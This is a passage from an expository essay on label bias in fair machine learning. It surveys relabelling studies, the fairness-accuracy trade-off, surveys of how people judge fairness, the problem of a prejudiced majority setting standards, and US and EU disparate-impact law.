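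Experts can also relabel some of the cases. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes, with bullying as an example, a method that a team at Facebook used to check the people who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. An expert in the rules judges a sample of the same posts, and the team treats the expert's answers as correct.

Comparing error rates with the expert's answers would not be enough, because those rates depend on how many easy posts each group writes. The team instead uses signal detection theory, a psychological model in which a labeller reports a post when the evidence against it passes a threshold. If the strength of evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless posts and one for bullying, the labeller's error rates reveal the threshold t and the distance d between the curves:

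t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a standard bell curve into a position on it. Combining t and d with the share of posts that are bullying gives the probability of bullying above which the labeller reports a post.

Suppose 20 percent of group A's posts and 5 percent of group B's are bullying, and d is 2 for both. A labeller who reports every post that is more likely than not to be bullying will report 4.5 percent of A's harmless posts and 0.7 percent of B's. The labeller holds both groups to the same standard, even though the error rates suggest bias against group A.

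Relabelling could also show which of the three histories of the second small dataset is true. If the employer had experts review 20 of the 50 rejected women, chosen at random, they would find about eight qualified women under the first history, two under the second and none under the third. If they found none, they could review the men the employer hired to distinguish the third history, in which 20 of the 50 hired men were unqualified, from a record with no mistakes. But the experts would need an agreed standard of who is qualified. Facebook's experts apply the platform's written rules, so their labels can show whether labellers follow the rules but not whether the rules are fair.

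## What changes when models are scored on better labels

When researchers have both biased and better labels for the same people, they can train a model on the biased labels and score it on both. The difference between the scores shows how large the error is in the usual test, which uses only the biased labels. Few datasets have two sets of labels, so researchers often start with labels they treat as correct and add the bias themselves.

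### Adding bias to simulated data

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers cite label bias as a reason to build fair models but ignore it when testing them. To avoid this, Wick and colleagues simulated their data. One dataset was artificial, with true labels that did not depend on the protected attribute. For another, they took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded reoffending labels as correct and dropped people until both groups had the same reoffending rate. They then introduced random errors into the true labels to make them biased, controlling how often the errors occurred.

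They compared an ordinary model trained on the biased labels with three models that aimed at demographic parity. One of the three minimised

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + η × (p̄_a − p̄_b)²

The first term is small when the model gives the recorded labels a high probability. The second term is a penalty weighted by η, where p̄_a and p̄_b are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label in the two groups. The penalty doesn't depend on labels, so the researchers could calculate it on a separate pool of people without recorded outcomes.

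The fairer models sometimes scored worse than the ordinary model on the biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. When scored on the true labels, the same models did better than the ordinary one, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

This result follows partly from the design. The true labels satisfied demographic parity, so any model that violated it had to be wrong about somebody. The fair-world theory in *How to be fair?* implies the same. Wick and colleagues admit that their argument can look circular, but reply that a fair model need not be accurate, since random guessing is also fair.

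The test that kept the original difference between the groups in the COMPAS labels is more informative than the one that made the groups equal. When the label bias was small, the fair models were less accurate than the ordinary model, even on the labels treated as true. They became more accurate only once the bias was large enough.

In another experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20 percent and made positive cases from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. The two fair methods that relied on the training data then overcompensated and favoured the disadvantaged group. The model with the penalty on unlabelled people kept selection rates nearly equal, because those cases had not been made rarer in the unlabelled data. It was also more accurate than the ordinary model on both the true and the biased labels, so fairness does not always reduce accuracy, even when accuracy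 is measured against biased labels.

### Guessed and actual exam results

Real people's bias may be less regular than simulated bias, so Lenders and Calders (2022) asked volunteers to predict school students' exam results in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*. Lenders later used this dataset to study relabelling. The volunteers' predictions are the biased labels, and the real results are the better ones. Lenders and Calders regard the exam as fair because every student had a chance to show what they could do, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have worked.

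The researchers expected the volunteers to underrate boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazy and immature, and a pilot study confirmed this. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the experiment also primed the volunteers against boys. The volunteers' guesses are real human judgments, but the researchers partly caused the bias in them.

The fuller account of the dataset, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), found that some methods did well in the usual tests but not on the real results. *ABCFair* examined this pattern with a larger set of methods. The researchers trained neural networks on the guesses for 856 students, with 20 features per student, and varied how strongly each method enforced fairness. They scored the networks against both the guesses and the real results, and averaged the scores over five random splits of the data.

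The measure of unfairness was the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. In the hiring record, for example, the overall selection rate is 40 percent, the men's rate is 50 percent and the women's is 30 percent, so the violation of demographic parity is 10/40, or 0.25.

When the researchers scored the networks on the guesses, accuracy fell as fairness rose, but on the exam results, accuracy and fairness rose together. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse than the other methods on the exam results. A developer who had only the guesses would therefore have tended to choose the wrong method. A likely reason is that a method can score well on the guesses only by repeating many of the volunteers' mistakes.

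The gain in accuracy may also have a simpler cause. *ProbLog4Fairness* reports only 67 girls and 82 boys who failed the exam. If those are all the failures among the 856 students, a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 83 percent of the time. The volunteers failed far too many boys, so a fairness method could gain accuracy just by passing more of them, even if it was poor at picking which boys should pass.

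The dataset is also small, and five random splits of the same 856 students cannot show whether the result would hold for other students or other volunteers. *ABCFair* acknowledges that the exam results probably contain some bias too, although it calls them unbiased for brevity. The comparison still supports the main conclusion, because the exam results only need to be closer to the truth than the guesses, and they almost certainly are.

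*ProbLog4Fairness* used the same data to test a method that explicitly models the bias. On the exam results, it had a better F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, than the other fairness methods. On the guesses, the others appeared better. But the researchers assumed they knew how often the bias changed a label, which an employer with only its own records would not know.

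### Adding bias to real records

Legast and colleagues added controlled bias to real records. They chose datasets in which the groups already had similar outcomes and assumed those outcomes were fair. The largest datasets came from two online courses at the Open University, with 7,040 and 7,632 students. In both courses, the pass rate for men was about 2.5 percentage points lower than for women, so the researchers treated men as the disadvantaged group.

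To create label bias, they lowered the scores of the disadvantaged group before applying the pass mark:

biased score = original score − β × s + random noise

Here s is half the range of the scores, and β sets the strength of the bias. If grades ran from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 would take 3 points off every boy's grade. Before noise is added, a boy with 12 points would drop to 9, below a pass mark of 10.

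The researchers trained models on the biased labels, applied eight fairness methods and scored the results on both the biased and the original labels. In the science course, the two best methods on the original labels were versions of reject option classification, which changes only the model's least confident predictions. Both looked poor on the biased labels. Massaging, deleting the protected attribute and adjusting predictions to satisfy equalized odds looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones.

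Legast and colleagues found that several methods improved both fairness and accuracy on fair labels, and they conclude that the two do not trade off there. Their results show that a trade-off can be avoided when the groups have nearly equal outcomes, but not that every fairness method avoids it. In the few cases where the equalized odds adjustment made models fairer, it usually made them less accurate, even on the original labels. The best method for handling label bias also reduced accuracy on a balanced set of 532 school students when the bias was weak.

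Better labels don't help if certain kinds of people are missing from the test data. Changing labels did not affect measured demographic parity, but removing people distorted all five measures the researchers used. In one experiment, they removed mainly low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group. A correct model would then select a larger share of the group's remaining members, but massaging corrected this difference as if it were bias, which increased unfairness.

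These results affect how an organisation should use a small supply of good labels. Ceccon and colleagues, as cited by Legast and colleagues, suggest saving high-quality data about the disadvantaged group for testing instead of training. The Open University experiments give this some support. When biased selection harmed a model, training without the disadvantaged group could make the model fairer if enough good data about the other group remained. This approach worked less well in the smaller school datasets, and it relies on the same features predicting success in both groups.

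### Résumés with randomly chosen ages

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used better evidence that the labels were biased. Its data came from a field experiment in which the economists Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security across 11 US cities. They gave the applicants comparable skills and ages of about 30, 50 or 65, then recorded which ones employers called back.

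Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. Employers called back 19 percent of the young applicants (2,505 of 13,401) and 14 percent of the older ones (3,587 of 25,532). Because the economists had randomised the applicants' ages, the difference is strong evidence of age discrimination. In an ordinary hiring record, the same difference might reflect qualifications.

Randomisation shows that the callback rates should be equal, but not which employers' decisions were wrong. To choose labels to change, Sariola and colleagues estimated the effect of age on each applicant's chances. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks. They then asked it for two predictions per applicant, one with the age set to young and one with it set to older:

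estimated effect = predicted chance if young − predicted chance if older

The repair takes a callback away from the young applicant with the largest estimated effect and gives one to an older applicant who had none. It repeats this until both groups have the same callback rate.

The researchers compared this with a common fairness method that equalises the rates by deleting data. They randomly removed older applicants without a callback from the training set until the rates matched. This would remove about 6,300 people on the full counts. Random deletion multiplies every older applicant's odds of a callback by the same factor, so it undoes the discrimination only if employers penalised all older applicants to the same degree.

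Each trained model selected the 16 percent of test applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, matching the overall rate in the data. The researchers measured fairness as the false positive rate for young applicants minus the rate for older ones. A false positive is an applicant the model selects despite a "no callback" label. A positive gap means the model gives undeserved callbacks to young applicants more often, which disadvantages older ones, and a negative gap means the reverse. The table gives the results for the random forest.

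| Training data | Test labels | False positive gap | Group apparently at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 0.038 | Older |
| Rates equalised by deletion | Recorded | −0.031 | Young |
| Rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 | Older |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 | Older |

Deletion seemed to overcorrect slightly when scored on the recorded labels, putting young applicants at a disadvantage. When scored on the repaired labels, it still put older applicants at a disadvantage, by about as much as using no fairness method had seemed to on the recorded labels. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the gap from 0.042 to 0.017. With a neural network, the gap after deletion was 0.095 on the repaired labels.

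Repairing the labels can reverse the gap in false positive rates between groups even though the model selects the same people, because the repair changes who counts as a false positive. In an invented example from Sariola and colleagues, the repair changes the labels of 20 young applicants from "callback" to "no callback" and makes the opposite change for 20 older applicants. The model had selected 15 of the 20 in each group, so the 15 older applicants count as false positives before the repair and the 15 young applicants do after it.

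| | Applicants labelled "no callback" | Selected by the model | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, recorded labels | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Older, recorded labels | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Young, repaired labels | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Older, repaired labels | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The 15 young applicants become false positives, and the 15 older ones stop being false positives. The gap grows from 10 points to about 31, although the model has not changed. In both examples, scoring against the recorded labels understates the unfairness. Parikh and colleagues saw the same effect when they shrank the outlines of women's faces.

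Stronger discrimination made the recorded labels more misleading. Sariola and colleagues removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates reached 10 points, about twice the original. The random forest's gap was then −0.038 on the recorded labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones. Repairing the training labels reduced the gap on repaired labels to 0.049.

### How far to trust the repaired labels

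The repaired labels are partly a guess. Randomisation justifies equal callback rates, but it does not determine what the common rate should be. The repair keeps the total number of callbacks almost constant, which gives both groups a rate of about 15.6 percent on the full counts. Employers without an age bias might instead have called back 19 percent of all applicants. In that case, no young applicant would lose a callback, and about 1,190 older applicants would gain one.

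How the repair chooses older applicants is a bigger problem. The researchers reason that it should help people who would have received a callback if they had been younger, which suggests choosing those with the largest estimated effect, but the algorithm as printed chooses those with the smallest. The forest rates these people relatively highly as older applicants, so a similar model is more likely to have selected them already. Relabeling them as callbacks removes false positives among older applicants and makes the gap look larger. The printed rule may be a printing error, but if the experiments used it, the gaps on the repaired labels are probably too large.

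The size of the reported change is also hard to explain from the published counts, on which about 408 swaps would equalise the callback rates. Even if the model had selected all 816 people involved, these swaps would move the false positive gap by less than 0.055, but the reported gap moved by 0.073, from −0.031 to 0.042. Either the repair changed more labels than necessary, or something else differed between the two tests. The results are therefore better evidence that biased labels can hide discrimination than of how much they hid in this case.

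The models also predicted callbacks poorly. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random applicant who got a callback above a random applicant who didn't, and guessing would score 0.5. The random forest scored only about 0.58 and the neural network about 0.59. Repairing the training labels lowered AUC by about another 0.01. Because the applicants were fictitious, nobody can check who would have done the job well, and the repaired labels only estimate what employers would have done without age discrimination.

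In a further experiment, randomisation no longer supported the repair. Employers valued Spanish, so the researchers resampled the data until 90 percent of young applicants and 10 percent of older ones spoke it. After deletion, the neural network's gap was −0.11 on the recorded labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones. But the young applicants now had a relevant skill more often, so an employer without any age bias would have called more of them back. Forcing equal callback rates here assumes that employers should ignore the difference in Spanish, and the original experiment did not show that they should. Ordinary employers have the same problem because their real applicants' skills may differ by age.

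### Is the trade-off an artefact?

The lawyer Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and these experiments support that view. Developers may want to know who will be a good employee, but they measure accuracy against a proxy, such as similarity to people hired in the past. If the proxy is biased, a fairness constraint can bring the predictions closer to the real target while making them look less accurate. Liou's tests with semi-synthetic data, described earlier, fit this pattern.

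Cofone adds that developers can usually train several models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. If so, a fairer model may lose little accuracy even when scored on the recorded labels. For example, on a US census task about public health insurance in *ABCFair*, one method met every fairness limit in the main tests without ranking people less accurately, even though only the recorded labels were available.

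Cofone accepts that the trade-off is real when three conditions hold:

- The definition of fairness does not itself refer to accuracy.
- The output variable closely tracks what the developer wants to predict.
- The output variable is not biased.

Loan repayment can meet the second and third conditions. If a lender with a good credit model has to approve every group at the same rate, more of its borrowers may default.

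The first condition is too strict. Equalized odds requires errors to be equally common in each group, but it does not require them to be rare. A developer can meet it by making the predictions for one group worse, as the Broward County example showed.

The third condition has better support. Wick and colleagues found that fairness reduced accuracy on the labels they treated as true when the groups really differed and label bias was weak. This is expected, because if two groups' true repayment rates differ, approving their loans at equal rates must produce some mistakes, however good the labels are. Legast and colleagues found little conflict between fairness and accuracy partly because they chose datasets without such differences.

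Recent results on recorded labels show that the accuracy lost when a fairness constraint is applied also depends on the model. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group after training, using eight evaluations in fields such as lending, criminal justice and health. In data on 18,692 law students, where the label was passing the bar exam, the method cut the racial gap in positive predictions by 96 to 97 percent for all three models tested. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one model, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for a random forest.

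All three models used the same labels, so label bias alone cannot explain why their losses in accuracy differ so much. The figures also overstate how much accuracy is lost to the fairness constraint. The method chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with positive and negative labels, while the original models used ordinary thresholds. That change can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint, and Narla did not measure its effect separately.

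The method did not always improve fairness. It narrowed the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. Some of the failures came from tiny groups, such as a single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 large-gap cases.

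Narla's lending results are harder to attribute to biased labels. One model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest, although they defaulted only 1.4 times as often. The constraint made the rates almost equal by raising the share of predicted defaulters from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income group, although only 20 percent of borrowers had defaulted. Changing the thresholds caused some of this increase, but a lender that followed the new predictions would turn away many people who would have repaid, including many with low incomes.

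## Who decides what the correct outcome is

Someone has to write down the fair labels before anybody can compare a model with them. Saravanakumar defines a fair outcome as one that society regards as correct. This definition assumes that a society has one view of correct outcomes, that researchers can find out what it is, and that employers ought to follow it. Surveys give some evidence of what people think, but they cannot show that employers ought to act on those views.

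### What people choose in surveys

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the fairness measure that best matches ordinary people's judgments. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge software that predicts reoffending, and another 100 to judge software that predicts skin cancer. Each screen showed ten invented people with their race, sex and true outcomes, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they thought more discriminatory and explained why. After at most 20 screens, the researchers estimated which of four fairness measures each person's answers followed.

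Demographic parity matched 80 percent of the participants in the crime scenario and 73 percent in the cancer scenario. None of the other measures (equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal precision) matched more than 4 percent. The remaining participants did not clearly fit any measure. Most people compared the predictions for each group and ignored the true outcomes on the same screen, although the researchers had expected most to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

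Demographic parity may have won partly because it is the easiest measure to see. To check this, the researchers calculated all four measures for 20 more people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, which the paper wrongly describes as a majority. The word "discriminatory" may also have drawn attention to differences between groups. In a separate survey, participants could trade some overall accuracy for more equal accuracy between men and women. They put more weight on overall accuracy when mistakes could affect life expectancy or time in jail, and one participant asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

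Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked about fairness between individuals instead of groups. They told 200 Americans that a loan officer had $50,000 to divide between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants rated three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, giving half to each, or dividing the money in proportion to the rates. If the rates were 70 and 40 percent, the proportional shares would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

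Participants rated the proportional division fairer than an equal one at all four pairs of rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55 and 50 percent or 70 and 40 percent. The difference between those two options was not significant when the rates were 90 and 10 percent or 100 and 20 percent.

In a second experiment, 1,800 other people learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. They still favoured the proportional division in most comparisons. But when the rates were 70 and 40 percent, they thought an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues conclude that their results support the principle of affirmative action.

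Most people in the first study judged fairness without considering outcomes, while people in the second study wanted outcomes to determine the shares. The two results are compatible, because one concerns groups and the other individuals, and a lender can divide money but an employer can't divide a job. But a developer looking for society's notion of fairness would get a different answer from each study.

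The samples also limit what either study can show about a whole society. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, 74 percent of participants were liberal, compared with 33 percent of the US population, and 12 percent were Black. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, but they could easily have missed one with so few Black participants.

Even if everyone agreed on demographic parity, that would not produce fair labels, because the measure does not determine which rejected women an employer should accept.

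### The ethical positions behind rival definitions

Test researchers had already connected their disagreements about fairness to disagreements about ethics. In 1976, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt described three ethical positions:

- Unqualified individualism selects the people with the best predicted performance and uses any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex.
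- Qualified individualism also selects on predicted performance, but refuses to use race or sex even if they would improve the prediction.
- The quota position gives each group a share of the places, which somebody has to choose in advance.

Two of Cole's examples, described earlier, show how these positions differ. In the first, the same test score predicts the same performance in both groups. In the second, the test underrates minority applicants. The table gives the share of minority applicants selected, then the share of majority applicants.

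| Position | Scores mean the same in both groups | Scores underrate the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism | 4.5%, 23.9% | 20%, 20% |
| Qualified individualism | 4.5%, 23.9% | 4.5%, 23.9% |
| Quotas in proportion to applicants | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |

In the first example, both kinds of individualist object to quotas. In the second, the unqualified individualist selects the same share of each group as a quota would require, while the qualified individualist refuses to consider group membership, which leaves the minority with far fewer places. People can therefore agree about a selection while holding different principles, and a survey that covers only one case may not reveal the difference.

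The same positions appear in the debate about machine learning. A clinic that uses race to estimate diabetes risk follows unqualified individualism. A bank that refuses to use ethnicity, although ethnicity would improve its predictions, follows qualified individualism. Hunter and Schmidt concluded that statistics could not settle the choice between these positions, and admitted that they themselves could not agree on a definition of fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Robert Linn, another test researcher, wrote in the same year that "values are implicit in the models" and that people need to address those values explicitly.

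Letting experts decide would not avoid the problem. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Cole's 2001 remark that the testing profession and the public often disagree about fairness. Experts can work out what each position implies, but this does not give their values more authority than other people's.

### Society's view as something to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain how values enter a measurement before anyone calculates a result. Like Friedler and colleagues, they distinguish a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness, from its measurement. Many US school districts infer effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year, which suggests that the procedure is unreliable.

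A reliable procedure can still measure the wrong thing. To check whether it is valid, researchers have to define what they are trying to measure and consider the effects of using the measurements. If a district dismisses teachers with low scores, for example, teachers may narrow their lessons to what the test covers. Deciding whether that result is acceptable requires a view about what schools are for.

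Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In the COMPAS dispute, one side wanted a high-risk score to mean the same thing for Black and white defendants (predictive parity), while the other wanted both groups to be misclassified at similar rates (equal error rates). The two sides therefore disagreed about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that framing the dispute as mathematics hid this from the people the scores affected.

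They also criticise a well-known proposal by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues to treat similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society". Like Green and Hu, they point out that people disagree about what makes two people similar, and the phrase hides that disagreement. Saravanakumar's "socially acceptable" correction function has the same problem.

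Society's notion of correct outcomes is a construct, so researchers can apply Jacobs and Wallach's tests to surveys of it. Different surveys of the same notion should give similar results, and small changes in a question should not change the answers much. Support for demographic parity in the cancer scenario fell from 73 percent to 45 percent (9 of 20 people), which may be a sign that the answers are unstable, although 20 people are too few to show much. There is stronger evidence that the form of a question affects the answers.

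### Judging facts and judging violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and asked 20 people to judge each item in each of two conditions.

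In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. If someone reported any of them, the researchers counted the answer as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and selected the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when the researchers asked directly about violations, although the two conditions should give the same results because each rule depends only on the three features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions produced significantly different answers for 37.8 percent of the meals. The figure was 63.3 percent for meals on which at least a fifth of the people in the descriptive condition disagreed with the rest.

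People in the normative condition also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so they judged the facts differently too. Telling people in the descriptive condition what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school, did not remove the difference. It also did not matter whether people in the normative condition gave their verdict before or after identifying the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

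Models trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. Balagopalan and colleagues tested image and text models against normative labels, which are people's direct judgments of violations. Under all four codes, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved it by only 2.1 percent.

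Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. The threshold for reporting a violation then depends, like the cut-offs for loans and detention, on how bad each kind of mistake is. It is 50 percent if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, and 75 percent if a false accusation is three times as bad. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as "large" might therefore call it large in a factual survey but not find its owner in breach of the rules.

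Labels meant to reflect a social standard have the same problem. An employer might ask reviewers which rejected applicants had the required skills, apply an agreed rule to their answers and call the results fair labels. If the employer instead asked whom it had wrongly rejected, the same reviewers might give the hiring managers the benefit of the doubt and name fewer people. A correction function that combines facts with a rule can therefore produce labels that its supporters would reject.

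But the experiment does not show that direct judgments are better, because the models trained on them were tested against the same kind of label, which gave them an advantage. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts before applying a rule, or reach a verdict first and then justify it. Direct judgment also gives people room to be more lenient towards some groups than others. The invented rules covered everyday matters, and all the participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the size of the effect may differ for trained judges or hiring panels.

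### When the majority is prejudiced

Suppose researchers overcame these difficulties and found that most people in a society believed women should not do a certain job. A model that rejected every woman for that job would be fair by Saravanakumar's definition. People who campaigned against the rejections would be mistaken about fairness until they persuaded a majority, and then the same rejections would become unfair. But we would normally say that the campaigners were right from the start. This is the main objection to defining fairness by social agreement, and it succeeds because the definition leaves no way to call a society's standard unfair.

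Institutions have used prejudiced standards that looked respectable. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the college entrance essay to covert attempts by Ivy League universities to reduce the number of Jewish students, who had been winning a growing share of places through entrance exams. If researchers had defined correct decisions by these universities' admissions standards, they would have counted the exclusion as correct.

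Surveys of ordinary people can make the same mistake. Srivastava and colleagues say they study what people believe, but they also argue that the most appropriate measure of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. By contrast, *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2023) argues that human and societal judgment should govern fair solutions to collective decisions. One reason to take public judgment seriously is that people may refuse to cooperate with a system they consider unfair. But their cooperation affects whether a system works rather than whether it is fair, and people have also cooperated with unfair systems.

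Asking more people does not help if they share a prejudice. Suppose men and women are equally qualified, and each reviewer independently accepts a man with probability 55 percent and a woman with probability 45 percent. With one reviewer, the gap in acceptance rates is 10 percentage points. If the employer follows the majority of its reviewers, the gap grows to about 15 points with three reviewers, 39 points with 25 and 69 points with 101.

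Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect mathematically in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. When all the reviewers lean the same way, the paper's upper limit on the gap under majority vote grows with the square root of the number of reviewers until it reaches the maximum possible gap.

Singer and colleagues also prove that the gap in a large crowd's labels approaches the gap in the true labels if enough reviewers are reliable. If reliable reviewers are right 60 percent of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than 83 percent of the crowd must be reliable to guarantee this. The result also applies only where a true label exists, and there may be none when the crowd votes on what employers ought to value. Singer and colleagues add that true labels may be unfair, so they offer an algorithm that limits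 the gap in selection rates. The developer sets that limit, so the crowd no longer determines the standard alone.

### Justification, participation and deliberation

Defenders of a social standard can reply that it could rest on public justification, for example, rather than a simple opinion poll. Many political philosophers, including John Rawls, hold that rules binding everyone must be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. A rule against hiring women would fail this test however popular it was, because there is no reason for it that women could accept.

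This handles the clearest cases of prejudice, but it does not select a single standard. Both kinds of individualist and supporters of quotas can give public reasons for their positions. Two colleges could likewise defend different values of Darlington's k. Somebody also has to decide which citizens and reasons count as reasonable, and a prejudiced society may decide that badly too.

Another reply gives a larger role to the people affected by the decisions. Jacobs and Wallach want arguments about values to be open to those people, and Balagopalan and colleagues recommend considering representative participation in public oversight. The history of testing shows that participation can raise objections that no study of grades would reveal. In 1969, while researchers were studying whether tests predicted grades equally well for Black and white students, the new Association of Black Psychologists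 called for a moratorium on standardised tests, objecting that institutions used them to deny people economic opportunities. Supporters of testing replied that interviews might introduce more subjective bias.

People affected by a decision may disagree about the correct outcome, and including them all does not determine how to settle the disagreement. If 12 of 100 participants belong to a minority, the other 88 can outvote them, so even a representative panel can reproduce the majority's prejudice. Giving the minority more votes or a veto would prevent this, but somebody would have to justify the extra power and decide who speaks for the group. Other affected people also have claims, as in a dispute about bail, where both defendants and possible victims have a strong interest in the result.

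Deliberation gives people a chance to change their opinions before anyone counts them. Participants hear evidence, give reasons and answer objections, which could expose a prejudice that a quick survey would only record. Participants in Srivastava's and Saxena's surveys had no such chance because they answered alone, and some of Srivastava's participants said they needed more context. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly suggest collecting judgments in settings designed to reduce bias, although this would cost much more than using existing labels.

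The design of a deliberation can influence its result. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which jurors were less likely to convict if they estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime before deliberating. Requiring unanimity protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also favours the default outcome when the group cannot agree. If an employer needs a unanimous panel to change its hiring labels, one member can keep all 20 qualified women recorded as rejections.

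None of these procedures can guarantee a fair standard. They may still give an institution good reason to act on a standard that people still dispute, much as a court can enforce a verdict even though juries sometimes make mistakes. Statutes, a society's codified standard, have similar authority, and an employer has to obey them even if it thinks they are wrong.

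## What the law allows

Law is the most explicit statement of a society's standard, because legislatures and courts have written down which decisions an employer may not make. But two parts of discrimination law can conflict. The first forbids treating people differently because of their sex or race. The second restricts rules that treat everybody alike but exclude one group more often. An employer that follows the pattern of its past hiring decisions may violate the second part, and adjusting those decisions by group to correct the pattern may violate the first.

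### Treatment and impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman is disparate treatment. Disparate impact does not require a discriminatory motive. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the idea to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work.

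A disparate-impact case about hiring has traditionally had three steps, which Knappenberger (2026) sets out in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice causes a significant gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

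Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as initial evidence of disparate impact. Model A, which copies the hiring record, falls below that threshold because it selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, a ratio of three-fifths. Like demographic parity, this comparison uses no labels.

The employer's defence does need a label. Under Griggs, the employer must show that the practice relates to the work, so matching past hiring decisions perfectly would not be enough. The 1978 guidelines warn that supervisors' ratings, a common measure of performance, may be biased. If the rejected women could prove that they were qualified, they could offer model B as the alternative. Disparate-impact law therefore comes close to using the true label, although it starts from selection rates.

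The ban on disparate treatment limits what an employer can do about a gap between groups. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. By analogy, correcting a model during development is legally safer than overriding its decisions about particular applicants.

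EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

### Measures that preserve the record

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell ask which fairness measures suit EU law. They classify each measure by whether a model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly (Ŷ = Y for every person) always passes it. If it does, the measure is "bias preserving", because a model can satisfy it by repeating any bias in those labels. If such a model can fail, the measure is "bias transforming".

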